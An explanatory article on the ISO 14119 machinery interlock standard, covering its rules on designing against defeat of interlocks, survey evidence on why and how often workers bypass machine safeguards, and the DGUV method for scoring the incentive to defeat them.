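# ISO 14119 and the motivation to defeat machine interlocks

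## What ISO 14119 asks of machine designers

ISO 14119 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens the door or fence around its dangerous parts. It sets out how designers should choose and mount interlocks and what they should do about workers disabling them.

A milling machine has a motor-driven shaft, called the spindle, that spins a cutter to shave metal off a block. On some machines, a sliding door separates the operator from the cutter, and a metal tongue on the edge of the door fits into a slot in a switch on the machine's frame. The control system allows the spindle to turn while the tongue is in the slot. When the operator opens the door, the tongue leaves the slot, the switch opens its circuit, and the control system stops the spindle. An operator who wants a clear view of the cutter while making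 a new part can push a spare tongue into the slot. The spindle can then turn with the door open until someone removes the tongue.

### The parts and their names

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a term for nearly everything in that picture. The door is a guard, a physical barrier that keeps people away from dangerous parts. The switch and tongue together are the interlocking device, or interlock, which is meant to prevent hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, "generally as long as a guard is not closed". It need not be electrical. The tongue is the actuator, the separate part that transmits the guard's state, closed or not closed, to the rest of the device. Other machines use a cam, magnet, reflector or radio tag instead. The part on the frame is the position switch, which has one part that senses the actuator and another that signals the result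 to the control system. The operator's trick worked because the switch detects only the tongue.

Some doors also need guard locking, a device that holds the guard shut until the danger has ceased, because parts such as spindles take time to stop. The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), required guard locking unless a person would take longer to reach the danger than the machine takes to stop. If the spindle runs on for four seconds and a hand can reach the cutter in one, an interlock alone is not enough. The same edition allowed two ways of unlocking, both of which make the operator wait. In one, the operator can request access at any time, which stops the machine, and the guard stays locked for longer than the machine takes to run down. In the other, the lock releases only once the danger is over.

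ISO 14119 covers the design, selection and application of interlocks, whatever their source of energy, and the parts of guards that actuate them. Other standards cover the strength and construction of the guard (ISO 14120) and what the control system does with the switch's signal (ISO 14118, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061). Where a standard exists for a particular kind of machine, and the designer has followed it, its requirements take precedence over those of ISO 14119. ISO wrote the document for machinery designers and people who draft product safety standards, and lists employers and employees only among those it can affect. An operator who defeats an interlock with a spare tongue may therefore be breaking his employer's rules or the law, but he isn't breaching ISO 14119, because its requirements apply to the machine's designer.

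### What counts as defeat

The 2024 edition of ISO 14119 defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it. As a result, someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protective measures.

The notes to the definition do much of the work, because they settle what "readily available" means. ISO lists screws, needles, pieces of sheet metal, keys, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. It counts the removal of the switch or the actuator, if the person does it with tools that the machine's normal use requires or that are easy to come by, such as screwdrivers, wrenches, hexagon keys and pliers. And it counts uncontrolled spare and master keys for interlocks that work by key, together with spare actuators for interlocks of every type. (The word "uncontrolled" stands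 in front of the keys; whether it also covers the spare actuators, the grammar leaves open.)

The list includes the milling machine operator's use of a spare tongue. If he had no spare, he could unscrew the real tongue from the door with the hexagon key he uses to change fixtures, and the list includes that too. A designer who follows the standard must therefore treat both acts as foreseeable.

Under this definition, whether an operator has defeated an interlock depends on how the designer intended the machine to be used, not on the operator's motive or whether anybody gets hurt. If the manufacturer supplies a setup mode in which the spindle turns slowly with the door open, and provides suitable protection for that mode, an operator who selects it is using the machine as intended and has not defeated the interlock. The standard's preferred remedy depends on designers being able to provide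 such modes.

### The order of the steps

ISO sells the standard for 227 Swiss francs. A free public preview contains the contents list, foreword, scope and definitions, and everything above about the 2024 edition comes from it. The preview omits the text of the clause on defeat, so the procedure listed below comes from a secondary account, *ISO 14119 (2013)*, which covers the second edition. Its publisher, Fortress Safety, makes interlocks.

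1. Apply the basic design measures.
2. Ask whether an incentive to defeat the interlock exists. If none is foreseeable, stop here.
3. If one exists, remove or reduce it by changing the design or by adding alternative operating modes. If that succeeds, stop here.
4. If the incentive remains, apply additional measures that make defeat harder.

Some evidence suggests that the current text follows the same order. Aartsen (2023), in *Schlüsseltransfersysteme*, a talk on trapped-key systems for the German manufacturer E. Dold & Söhne, described a 2022 draft of the revised clause. Under that draft, the designer starts with a questionnaire and needs no additional measures if the result is negative. If it is positive, the designer turns first to suitable operating modes and only then to additional measures. The clause's subheadings in the 2024 contents list follow a matching order, from system design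 through the procedure to the additional measures. Another reason to trust Fortress Safety's account is that the company insists the fourth step comes last, even though it has a commercial interest in that step, where designers look for better interlocks.

DGUV's *Schutzzäune und Verriegelungseinrichtungen* (2014), a set of slides from the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, counts as basic measures the subclauses of ISO 14119's 2013 edition on arranging and fastening the switch, arranging and fastening the actuator, and how the actuator operates the switch. To illustrate the last, suppose a door presses a switch's plunger when it is closed, and the machine runs while the plunger is down. A strip of tape over the plunger then defeats the interlock. The designer can instead have the door's opening movement push the plunger in and force the contacts apart, so that taping the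 plunger down keeps the machine stopped. Standards call this direct, or positive, mechanical action. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, the 2024 edition also requires designers to consider foreseeable defeat when they arrange and fasten the switches.

In the second step, the designer checks whether the operator has a reason to defeat the interlock, which depends more on the task than on the switch. The operator gains little from an open door in ordinary production, but gets a clear view of the first cut when setting up a new part. Setup therefore gives the operator a reason to defeat the interlock, and the designer goes on to the third step.

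Fortress Safety lists setting, tool changing, fault finding, maintenance and process observation as uses for a special mode. Here the designer might add a setup mode in which the spindle turns slowly, and only while the operator holds down a control called an enabling device. A window in the right place might work as well and cost less. If the operator can now see what he needs to see, the procedure ends and the plain tongue switch may stay. If he still has something to gain from the spare tongue, the designer must hide the switch, code the tongue so that an ordinary spare won't work, rivet it to the door, or take a similar measure.

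By 2007, ISO had given a reason to address the motive for defeating an interlock before adding tamper-resistant hardware. According to a note in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), an amendment to the first edition, removing the reason for defeat can be effective at preventing any defeat of the safety function. Hardware at the switch protects only the switch. An operator who still needs to see the cut but can't get past the coded tongue can tamper with the wiring or the fence next to the door instead. Fortress Safety likewise complains that when designs begin at step four, the problem "just moves elsewhere".

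### Requirements and informative annexes

The procedure is in clause 8 of the 2024 edition, "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". Guidance on judging the motivation is in Annex G, which ISO marks "informative". An informative annex explains and gives examples, and a designer can depart from it and still conform. The requirements of an ISO standard are in the body of the text, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and in any annexes marked "normative", such as Annex K on trapped keys.

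Under the 2007 amendment, designers "should" provide measures against defeat where the interlock itself has to resist it, and the extent of those measures "should" depend on how likely an attempt is and how dangerous the result would be. A risk assessment "shall" produce that information. A designer could therefore decline the recommendation for good reason, but still had to carry out the assessment.

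The designer of the milling machine therefore has to consider whether the operator would gain from defeating the door switch, but can use the table in Annex G or another method to assess that gain. European law follows the same division. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026) is the British printing of the European edition, which adopts ISO's text without modification. It lists the clauses that correspond to legal requirements on machinery, including Clause 8 and Annex K but not Annex G.

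### From 1998 to 2024

Older manuals and declarations cite the defeat rules under different numbers, so an inspector may need the concordance.

| Text | Rules on defeat | Guidance on incentive | Meaning of "defeat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, first edition | subclause 5.7 | no annex | no definition |
| 2007, amendment | subclause 5.7, rewritten | notes inside 5.7 | a note on defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner" |
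| 2013, second edition | clause 7 | Annex H | two definitions |
| 2024, third edition | clause 8 | Annex G | one definition |

The first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1998), appeared in Europe as EN 1088. It defined nine terms but did not define defeat. Its introduction states that a manufacturer's claim that a device complies "has no meaning" without reference to specific clauses, which buyers may still find useful. The introductions to the 2013 and 2024 editions do not include this statement.

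The 2007 amendment replaced subclause 5.7. ISO justified the change by citing research in some fields that showed operators often tried to defeat interlocks, and it attributed the possibility of defeat mainly to shortcomings in machine design. The amendment did not yet require designers to look for the incentive to defeat an interlock. They could either remove the foreseeable reason for defeat, for instance by providing operating modes for every foreseeable task in the machine's life, or take the detailed measures at the switch.

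The 2013 edition turned this option into a sequence in which designers apply the basic measures, then assess the motivation to defeat the interlock, and then consider any additional measures. It also added an annex to help with the assessment. According to DGUV, findings from a 2006 German study of defeat in metalworking helped define the new measures.

ISO has since withdrawn the 2013 edition in favour of the one of September 2024. The best-known novelty is a fifth type of interlock, the trapped-key system, in which a person can open a guard only with a key that some other lock on the machine gives up when the machine is safe. Fortress Safety's *The New Edition of ISO 14119* (2024) puts this and the new annex on faults in switches wired in series at the head of the changes. ISO's own foreword also mentions new test procedures and an "improved and renamed" table. Neither account mentions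 that the clause on defeat has a new title, though the change is a real one: in 2013 the clause was called "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices", and now it is the motivation that designers are to minimise. The retitling goes back at least to the draft that ISO put out for comment as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021). There the table of additional measures also received a name that confines it to cases where a foreseeable motivation "continues to exist". (The shift from clause 7 to clause 8 has a duller cause. ISO inserted a new clause on symbols further up.)

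The 2024 edition also narrows the definition of "defeat". The 2013 edition defined it as any action that disabled or bypassed an interlock, and had a separate entry for defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The new edition merges the two entries, so only the foreseeable kind counts as defeat. Electronically forging a coded radio tag was defeat under the old wording but probably isn't under the new one, because the equipment is not readily available. The change makes no practical difference to designers, since the measures were always aimed at tape and spare tongues. The scope statement is also slightly softer, and refers to "guidance on measures" where the 2013 text provided measures.

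The emphasis may not have moved far towards the incentive. During the redraft, Fortress Safety complained that the committee was concentrating on the additional measures and neglecting why an operator would want to defeat an interlock. Judging by the contents lists, system design and the procedure take up about two pages in the 2024 edition, the same as the corresponding general subclause in 2013. The additional measures have grown from about three pages to about five, while the annex on motivation has shrunk from five to four. Page counts are a crude measure, and one of the extra pages covers only trapped keys, but they do not suggest that the committee acted on the complaint.

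## Why people defeat interlocks, and how often

The German study that helped shape the 2013 edition of ISO 14119 started from a gap in the accident records. According to a DGUV press release on the study, more than 400,000 accidents between 1998 and 2004, or 60% of all accidents on stationary industrial machines, happened on machines that were apparently in proper working order. In some of those cases, the victim or a colleague had presumably defeated a safeguard. Safeguards include guards, with or without interlocks, and devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody breaks a beam. The insurers' statistics had no category for defeated safeguards, so from September 2003 to December 2005 researchers for the accident insurers asked people who were likely to know about them.

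### Two German estimates

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes the project's two questionnaires. The general one was two pages long and took a few minutes to fill in. The researchers gave it out at the insurers' training centres, mainly to the insurers' own inspectors and to safety engineers, and got 940 back. One question was what percentage of all safeguards had been defeated. Inspectors filled in the special questionnaire at a particular machine, after finding a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or after an employee had pointed one out. They recorded the machine, the method of defeat, the operating mode and the circumstances in the company. The inspector and the operator both rated the danger, and the operator could suggest improvements. Inspectors documented 202 cases this way.

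The safety experts who answered the general questionnaire estimated, on average, that 14% of safeguards were permanently defeated and 23% temporarily, which together make the 37% quoted in later literature. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes the 940 returns as enough for a valid estimate of defeat in metalworking firms, but nobody counted the defeated safeguards directly. The 202 documented cases don't show how common defeat is either, because inspectors filled in the form only where they already knew of a defeat. They are better evidence of why people defeat safeguards.

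*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (DGUV, 2024) reports a second survey, which DGUV's research institute ran between 2020 and 2022. This time there was one questionnaire of 16 questions, which took less than five minutes. The institute distributed it at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media advertisements, and 839 people answered. Just under 70% were occupational safety professionals, and 71.2% had more than ten years' experience.

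These respondents estimated, on average, that people defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines. On 17.2% they do so temporarily, for a certain task, and then restore the original state. On the other 10% the defeat is permanent. DGUV regards permanent defeat as a particularly high risk because it endangers people who don't know about it. If the milling machine operator leaves the spare tongue in the slot at the end of his shift, the next operator may open the door expecting the spindle to stop.

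The answers varied widely around these averages. Three sectors had more than 100 respondents each, which DGUV treats as the minimum for a conclusion about a sector. The estimate was 39.6% of machines in wood and metal, 23.6% in energy, textiles, electrical goods and media, and 22.4% in raw materials and chemicals. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees gave a higher estimate (37.1%) than those from firms with 250 or more (23.1%). More than half of the respondents worked in or for the larger firms and only 14% in or for the smallest, so a sample with more small firms would have produced a higher average.

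Neither survey gives a figure for interlocks alone, but the later one includes a question about how often people defeat each type of safeguard. For movable guards, which include interlocked doors, 45.4% of respondents answered "frequently" or "permanently". The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards such as fences, and 14.9% for light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. These percentages are shares of respondents, not shares of safeguards that are defeated.

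Studies in other countries have used different units again. Haghighi (2020), in *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*, a doctoral thesis from Polytechnique Montréal, summarises a survey of 300 Swiss companies by the accident insurer Suva in 2007. Suva concluded that defeat occurred in half of the companies, and 37% of those that responded admitted to it. The match with the German 37% is a coincidence, since one figure is a share of companies and the other a share of safeguards. A company counts as affected if it has a single defeated machine, so company figures will normally be higher than machine figures. Haghighi also cites a study that observed defeat in 19% of 40 American metal-fabrication firms. (As 19% of 40 is 7.6, the percentage probably has some other base.)

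### Has defeat declined?

At first sight the two German surveys suggest that defeat fell by about a quarter in some fifteen years.

| | 2003–2005 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 inspectors and safety engineers | 839 people, mostly safety professionals |
| Where the researchers reached them | insurers' training centres | trade fairs, seminars, journals, social media |
| Sector | metalworking | all sectors |
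| Unit | safeguards | machines |
| Permanent defeat | 14% | 10% |
| Temporary defeat | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% (wood and metal: 39.6%) |

The first study covered metalworking firms. Compared with the later figure for wood and metal, the closest sector, the estimate rose slightly, from 37% to 39.6%, rather than falling.

The change of unit from safeguards to machines has the opposite effect. Suppose a workshop has ten milling machines, each with an interlocked door at the front and another at the back, and operators have defeated 7 of the 20 interlocks, or 35%. This could affect as few as four machines (40%), if both interlocks are defeated wherever possible, or as many as seven (70%), if each defeated interlock is on a different machine. As long as every machine has the same number of safeguards, the share of machines affected can't be lower than the share of safeguards defeated.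 By this reasoning, 37% of safeguards in the first study would correspond to at least 37% of machines and possibly many more, in which case 39.6% of machines could be a real improvement. The press release on the first study did give the figure as "at least 37%" of machines, although it also dropped the restriction to metalworking.

Busy people filling in a short form probably did not distinguish carefully between safeguards and machines. The two groups of respondents also differed, since the first included inspectors who visit many firms, while the second consisted of people who chose to answer a survey about defeat, perhaps because they had seen a lot of it. Nobody has measured how much either factor affected the averages.

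DGUV also asked its later respondents whether people defeat more or fewer machines than ten years earlier. Fewer was the answer of 57.3%, while 18.5% had seen an increase and 24.2% no change. This is weak evidence of a decline, because nearly a quarter of the respondents had ten years' experience or less and so had not worked through the whole period, and most of the others had spent the decade trying to prevent defeat.

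This evidence is consistent with either a modest decline in interlock defeat in metalworking or no decline. The surveys are even less useful for judging whether ISO 14119 has worked, because the 2013 edition applied to new machines and DGUV did not ask how old the machines were. Dyson (2015), in *Machinery interlock standard changes*, pointed out that the 2013 edition did not directly affect machines already in use. Workshops keep machine tools for a long time, so many of those that respondents had in mind in 2020 must have been older than that edition.

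### Defeat in accident records

*Dangers of bypassing safety devices*, a warning from South Australia's workplace regulator, SafeWork SA, describes one such accident. A worker became trapped in a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a machine tool that follows a program, and suffered broken ribs. Inspectors found that somebody had overridden the door's interlock with a home-made metal key.

The share of machine accidents that involve defeat depends heavily on which accidents researchers collect. Haghighi's thesis reprints a literature review, written with Yuvin Chinniah and Sabrina Jocelyn, that covers 22 articles on machine accidents. In Quebec, 14 of 106 accidents involving moving parts (13%) were connected with defeat. Among 457 French reports on automated machinery, guards were present in 45%, and defeat seems to account for 30% of that group, or about 13% of the total. In France,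 8 of 31 accidents with industrial robots were connected with defeat. A British analysis of accidents on CNC machines, discussed below, linked defeat of interlocks to 11 of 23 cases in one database and 15 of 20 in another.

The British shares are much higher, probably because the types of machine differ. A CNC machine tool relies on its interlocked door, so someone injured by the cutter has quite likely got past the interlock. The Quebec collection includes accidents on machines that had no safeguard to defeat. The 13% is therefore a better guide to machinery in general, and the British figures are a better guide to enclosed machine tools, though they come from 43 cases.

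The experts in the 2006 study attributed 25% of accidents to defeat. Lüken and colleagues repeat that row label with a figure of 34%, apparently by mistake. Haghighi, working from the same project's publications, gives 34% as the share of companies that have a problem with defeat.

Haghighi uses the old 25% estimate to report that defeat caused more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in Germany in 2008. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, published a news item on the later survey, *GERMANY* (2022), which also attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeat. DGUV's full account of that survey contains no annual total, and the survey could not have produced one, because it asked whether an accident or near accident due to defeat had *ever* occurred at the respondents' companies. Of the respondents, 25.7% said an accident had occurred, and another 27.1% knew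 of a near accident. The 10,000 figure is most likely the old 25% estimate applied to the number of machine accidents, so it should not be quoted as a count.

These figures also don't show how much defeat raises the risk. About a quarter of machines are defeated and about a quarter of accidents are due to defeat, but this doesn't mean that defeat adds no risk, because most defeat is temporary. A machine that runs with its door open for ten minutes during setup counts in full towards the 27.2%, although it is protected for nearly all its working time.

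### What people gain from defeat

Lüken and colleagues report that experts most often considered defeat necessary for fault-finding on the machine (423 mentions), followed by setting (372), fault-finding in the work process (331) and tool changes (279). Automatic operation, in which a machine spends most of its productive life, received 143 mentions. The order was similar in the later survey, where 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks most often associated with defeat, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. According to DGUV, people doing these jobs need to watch the machine move and control it precisely. They have an incentive to defeat the safeguard if the manufacturer has supplied no safe mode for the job, or an inadequate one.

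The milling machine operator is therefore a typical case. Lüken and colleagues name the limited view of the process as an eminent reason for defeat. They also found machines on which certain operating modes were unusable unless somebody defeated a safeguard. The project's team drew up a list of benefits, which included faster work, better visibility and hearing, less physical effort, more freedom of movement and room for larger workpieces. (A scoring table for designers later grew out of this list.)

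According to DGUV's press release, the great majority of the defeated machines were recently built, so obsolete machinery was not the explanation. These machines also bore the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements.

The British evidence is more detailed but much narrower. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, had its laboratory study CNC machines. According to Haghighi, the researchers first analysed the accident databases, then interviewed managers and held group discussions with supervisors and operators in a small number of small and medium-sized engineering firms. According to the abstract of HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeat as the norm. It was common on "semi-CNC" machines, typically manual machines with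 computer control added later, and during setting, proving new programs, removing swarf (metal chips) and deburring (taking off rough edges). HSE warns that the sample was small and that the findings may not hold for the whole British engineering industry.

*How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, by Procter, lists several of the operators' complaints. Swarf soon scratched the clear panels, so even well-placed windows stopped being useful. Large or awkward workpieces would not fit behind the guard. Some operators claimed that they saved time by clearing swarf without stopping the machine, or by deburring one part of a workpiece while the cutter worked on another. Procter has an interest in better guards because his company makes them, but Haghighi's account of the same study matches his. Haghighi also describes a programming fault on some machines that forced operators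 who stopped to remove swarf to restart the program from the beginning. Even perfect visibility would not remove that reason to defeat the door interlock.

Experienced operators also told the British researchers that they could work safely without guards because they knew the hazards, kept their distance and ran the machine slowly. The German inspectors and operators rated the danger of the same defeated machines from one to six, and the operators' ratings were significantly lower. An operator who underestimates the danger needs only a small benefit to make defeat seem worthwhile.

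Haghighi, Chinniah and Jocelyn extracted 72 incentives to defeat safeguards from 24 papers and other sources and counted how many mentioned each. Tasks that people can't perform with the safeguard in place came first, with 13 mentions, and poor visibility came second, with 11. Unreliable safeguards that cause false alarms and needless stops had seven. Lack of commitment by managers had six, as did two incentives related to disturbed production and the pace of work. The ranking agrees with the surveys, partly because the review includes them. Three of the sources that mention visibility come from the German project of 2006, so the review counts one body of evidence three times. The counts also reflect what authors chose to write about, which may not be what motivates operators most.

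Suva collected more direct answers on unannounced visits in Switzerland. Its inspectors made 219 checks and, when they found defeated interlocks, obtained 149 replies from the people responsible.

| Reason given to Suva | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Saving time | 22.8% |
| Unsuitable machine | 15.4% |
| Poor ergonomics | 15.4% |
| Convenience | 13.4% |
| Ignorance or underestimation of the risk | 11.4% |
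| Habit | 8.7% |
| Did not know | 6.7% |
| Ordered or tolerated | 6.0% |

In almost a third of the replies, people blamed the machine. People an inspector has just caught have an obvious motive to do that, and perhaps an even stronger one not to name their boss.

Manufacturers' own employees also defeat safeguards. In the later German survey, 21.3% of respondents had known a manufacturer's staff to do so while working in the respondents' companies, mostly during installation, test runs and commissioning. Only 31.1% could rule it out. Several reported that fitters had explained how to defeat a safeguard, or that the machine had arrived with substitute actuators. The 2006 project had also found suppliers who described the method and provided the spanners. DGUV worries about the example this sets. The practice is also evidence of a design problem, because a fitter who has to defeat an interlock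 to get a new machine running is doing a task for which the machine has no convenient mode.

### Managers who know about it

The case for blaming management rests mainly on one question in the later survey. DGUV asked respondents whether a superior had been aware of it when somebody had defeated a safeguard. Of the respondents, 50.7% said yes and 16.9% gave a clear no. The first group estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines, and the second estimated 22.9%. In the first group, 36.8% said that accidents due to defeat had occurred in their companies, compared with 17.9% in the second. DGUV concludes that managers' behaviour has a "huge influence" on safety.

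The survey question does not fully support that conclusion. DGUV asked whether superiors knew about defeat but reports the answers as whether they tolerated it, so a superior who never noticed the spare tongue is counted as not tolerating it. Widespread defeat could also be what makes superiors aware of it, since one defeated machine is easier to overlook than ten. The same person answered both questions, so a respondent who pays close attention to defeat will probably report both more of it and more superiors who knew.

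If everybody answered both questions, the averages imply that the remaining third of respondents, who gave neither answer, put the share of machines at about 20%, lower than either of the other groups. If strict superiors kept defeat down, the share should be lowest in the companies where the answer was a clear no. It seems more likely that people who had seen little defeat also had little idea who knew about it.

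In DGUV's data, defeat was permanent on 10.9% of machines where superiors knew, nearly twice the 5.7% in the other group. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 22.1% and 17.2% for temporary defeat, a much smaller relative difference. This may be because the task gives people a reason to defeat the interlock, while the supervisor affects whether they restore it afterwards. But supervisors are also more likely to notice an interlock that has been defeated for months than one defeated for ten minutes, which could produce the same pattern.

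Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees reported more defeat, and they said more often that a manager knew about it (59.1%, against 45% in large firms). They also said less often that their firm considers defeat when it buys machines. Small firms may therefore have both tolerant managers and poorly chosen machines, and the survey can't separate the two effects. DGUV adds that every respondent who found defeat acceptable, at least in exceptional cases, came from a small firm, and gives their share as 18.6%. That can't be a share of the whole sample, because only 14% of the sample came from small firms.

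Other sources support a role for managers but do not measure it. Procter reports that British supervisors and managers often knowingly ignored the practice, and Haghighi's summary of the same research mentions performance bonuses and pressure to meet customers' deadlines. *Reducing Waste in Healthcare through Occupational Safety and Health Measures*, on manufacturing in Taiwan, describes firms in which employers themselves dismantle or switch protective devices to raise production. Dyson reports that, in HSE's experience, defeat tends to recur in the same organisations, and cites anecdotal evidence that it may continue despite enforcement. A lax company could explain this recurrence, but so could an awkward machine that remains in use after an inspection.

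### Design, management and a standard for designers

Even if DGUV's interpretation is right and tolerance explains the whole difference between the two groups, strict management would leave most of the problem in place. In companies where superiors knew of defeat, the share of affected machines would fall from 33% to 22.9%, the level in the other companies, which is a reduction of just under a third.

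The case for poor design has its own weakness, because it relies largely on the reasons people report. None of these surveys compares similar machines with and without a usable setup mode. The best indirect evidence is that the same respondents, describing the same companies, were three times as likely to report frequent or permanent defeat of movable guards as of light barriers and similar devices. Tolerant managers can't easily explain that difference, because a manager who ignores a defeated door would presumably ignore a defeated light barrier too. DGUV attributes it to people finding light barriers less of a hindrance. Some of the difference may arise because the companies have more doors than light barriers, and some because a door switch is easy to defeat with a spare tongue. Even so, the difference suggests that machine design plays a part.

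The two causes also work together. Lüken and colleagues observed that people who defeat safeguards work faster and often suffer no penalty, and that the combination encourages them. The milling machine operator uses the spare tongue to see the cut, and a supervisor who says nothing removes a reason not to. If the designer gives him the view by other means, the supervisor's silence matters much less. Strict supervision alone would help less, because the supervisor is not always there and the operator still can't see the cut. The evidence, imperfect as it is, therefore favours dealing with the incentive first, as ISO 14119 does.

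The evidence suggests that a standard for designers may not be enough. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), the full report of the first German project, made personal, technical and organisational recommendations. When DGUV asked in the later survey which measures help most, respondents also chose both technical and organisational ones. "Intelligent" safeguards came first with 72.4%, a category that includes both cameras able to tell people from machinery and controls that detect defeat. A clear commitment by management followed with 66.9%, then safeguards that are harder to defeat with 53.5% and more ergonomic ones with 41.5%. Stefan Otto, the DGUV specialist who wrote up the survey, told EUROGIP that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has user-friendly safeguards that people can't defeat. Most shop floors still need that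 supervision.

The standard's requirements can reach the supervisor only through the buyer. DGUV considers the purchase of a machine the most effective time to deal with defeat, because the customer can still ask how an operator is supposed to set it up or clear a jam. In the survey, 56.3% of respondents said their companies took defeat into account when buying machines, and 22.6% said they did not. The share that did was 65.2% in large firms and 34% in firms with fewer than 50 employees, where defeat is more common.

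## Listing the tasks and scoring the incentive

The second step in ISO 14119 is to find out whether operators would gain from defeating an interlock. The standard's annex on motivation gives designers a table for this. Ralf Apfeld, an engineer at IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, described the method in DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011). Apfeld confirms in *Überwachung von Schutztüren an Maschinen* (2014) that the annex in the 2013 edition is based on that publication. He wrote the 2011 publication for designers who want to know whether they may put the CE mark on a machine, buyers deciding whether to order one, and companies that already run one.

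### Tasks, modes and benefits

The assessor considers one safeguard at a time. They list the tasks people carry out on the machine over its life and mark the operating modes used for each. They then ask someone who knows how to operate the machine what benefits defeating the safeguard would bring when doing each task.

According to DGUV, the assessment assumes that all the planned modes and safeguards exist, and it must cover every manual intervention the machine requires. The means of defeat do not affect the score, so an interlock that takes an hour to bypass scores the same as one that takes a second if the door obstructs the work equally. Ease of defeat matters only in the fourth step, when the designer chooses additional measures.

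Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a manufacturer of safety switches and controls, includes a version of the table based on the standard. It has nine rows:

- initial operation
- program test or test run
- setup, adjustment, conversion and tooling
- machining
- swarf removal by hand
- changing the workpiece by hand
- troubleshooting by hand
- checking and random sampling
- measuring and fine tuning by hand

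The poster's five example modes are automatic, setup, test run, process monitoring and service.

Before scoring any benefit, the assessor asks whether each task is permissible in the mode in which people do it and whether they can do it at all without defeating the safeguard. If either answer is no, DGUV considers further scoring of that task pointless.

The question about modes covers defeat that doesn't involve tampering with the interlock switch. Some machines have a process-observation mode, which lets an operator watch production with few protective measures because the process leaves no room for more. DGUV notes that this mode is permissible only under narrow conditions, which only the company's own organisation can enforce. An operator who selects it to clear chips more quickly is using the machine in a way its designer did not intend, which DGUV counts as defeat.

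If both answers are yes, the operator rates what he would gain without the safeguard. He marks each of eleven benefits 0 for none, + for minor or ++ for substantial. Haghighi traces these benefits to the German study of 2006. The milling machine examples in the right-hand column below are illustrations and do not come from that study.

| Benefit | What it could mean at a milling machine |
|---|---|
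| Easier or more convenient work | no door to open for a quick look |
| Faster work, higher productivity | no wait while the spindle runs down |
| More flexibility, e.g. for larger workpieces | a long bar can stick out through the doorway |
| Higher precision | the operator can position the tool by eye from close up |
| Better visibility | no scratched window between him and the cutter |
| Better audibility | he can hear a worn tool begin to chatter |
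| Less physical effort | no heavy door to push all day |
| Reduced travel | he can reach the workpiece from where he stands |
| Greater freedom of movement | room for both arms and a measuring gauge |
| Improved flow of movement | he can load, check and unload in one sequence |
| Avoidance of interruptions | the program keeps running while he reaches in |

Pilz's version ends with an empty column, where an assessor can enter a benefit that the list lacks.

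### How marks become a result

Each task gets one of three levels. The 2018 German app and the later web tool use the same method, but the full rule is in DGUV's 2011 text.

| Incentive to defeat | Condition | DGUV's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | no + or ++ for the task | the safeguard does not get in the way, so no action is necessary |
| Present | at least one + or ++ | defeat would bring benefits, and somebody must look into it further |
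| High | the task takes place in a mode not meant for it, or is impossible without defeat | the machine is unsafe and needs improvement |

The incentive levels distinguish machines on which the safeguard is no hindrance, machines on which it is, and machines that nobody can run as the designer intended. Their names are a little misleading because they suggest a scale of temptation. A task with a single + has a "present" incentive, as does a task with a ++ for all eleven benefits, while a job that comes up once a year but is impossible with the door shut has a "high" incentive. The difference between + and ++ does not affect the level, although it can help a designer decide which hindrance to tackle first. DGUV's *A new app* (2018) confirms that even the most minor benefit indicates an incentive, and that a "no" to either preliminary question makes the machine unsafe however anyone rates the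 benefits.

DGUV's publications differ on what should follow a "present" result. The 2011 text calls for clarification, because the table alone can't show whether anyone would defeat the safeguard, which also depends on how much the hindrance bothers particular people and whether the company tolerates defeat. For a machine still in design, however, the same text treats the result as a sign of necessary improvements, and the 2018 sheet requires measures to reduce the incentive. The annex in the 2013 edition was milder. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) quotes it as telling the designer to check whether "improved practice-orientated safeguards are possible". Designers who follow the procedure in the body of the standard must still act on any incentive they find, so the milder wording gives them little room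 to leave a "present" result unaddressed.

The assessor rates a safeguard as a whole by the worst incentive level among its tasks. DGUV forbids weighting or averaging the tasks, because someone who defeats an interlock for a rare task may leave it defeated, and an average would hide that task.

Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, an engineer's column in a Canadian trade magazine, departs from this rule. The column turns the same eleven benefits into plain questions but recommends scoring each answer, defining an acceptable number and looking at the total as well. Tomei reasons, sensibly, that several small benefits can add up to a strong incentive. But a single small benefit may now fall below the acceptable number, which the German rule does not have, and be ignored. Whoever sets that number also decides how much hindrance operators should put up with.

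### An invented milling machine

The machine and figures in this example are invented. It is a milling machine with one interlocked door, a plain tongue switch and two operating modes. In automatic mode the spindle runs at working speed while the door is closed. In setup mode the door may be open, but the spindle turns slowly and only while the operator holds down an enabling device. The designer has asked an experienced operator to go through three tasks with her.

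During automatic machining, the operator loads a block, closes the door, starts the program and does other work until the part is finished. The machine is in the right mode for the task, and he doesn't need to open the door. When asked about the eleven benefits, he can't think of any he would gain by defeating the interlock, so the incentive is low.

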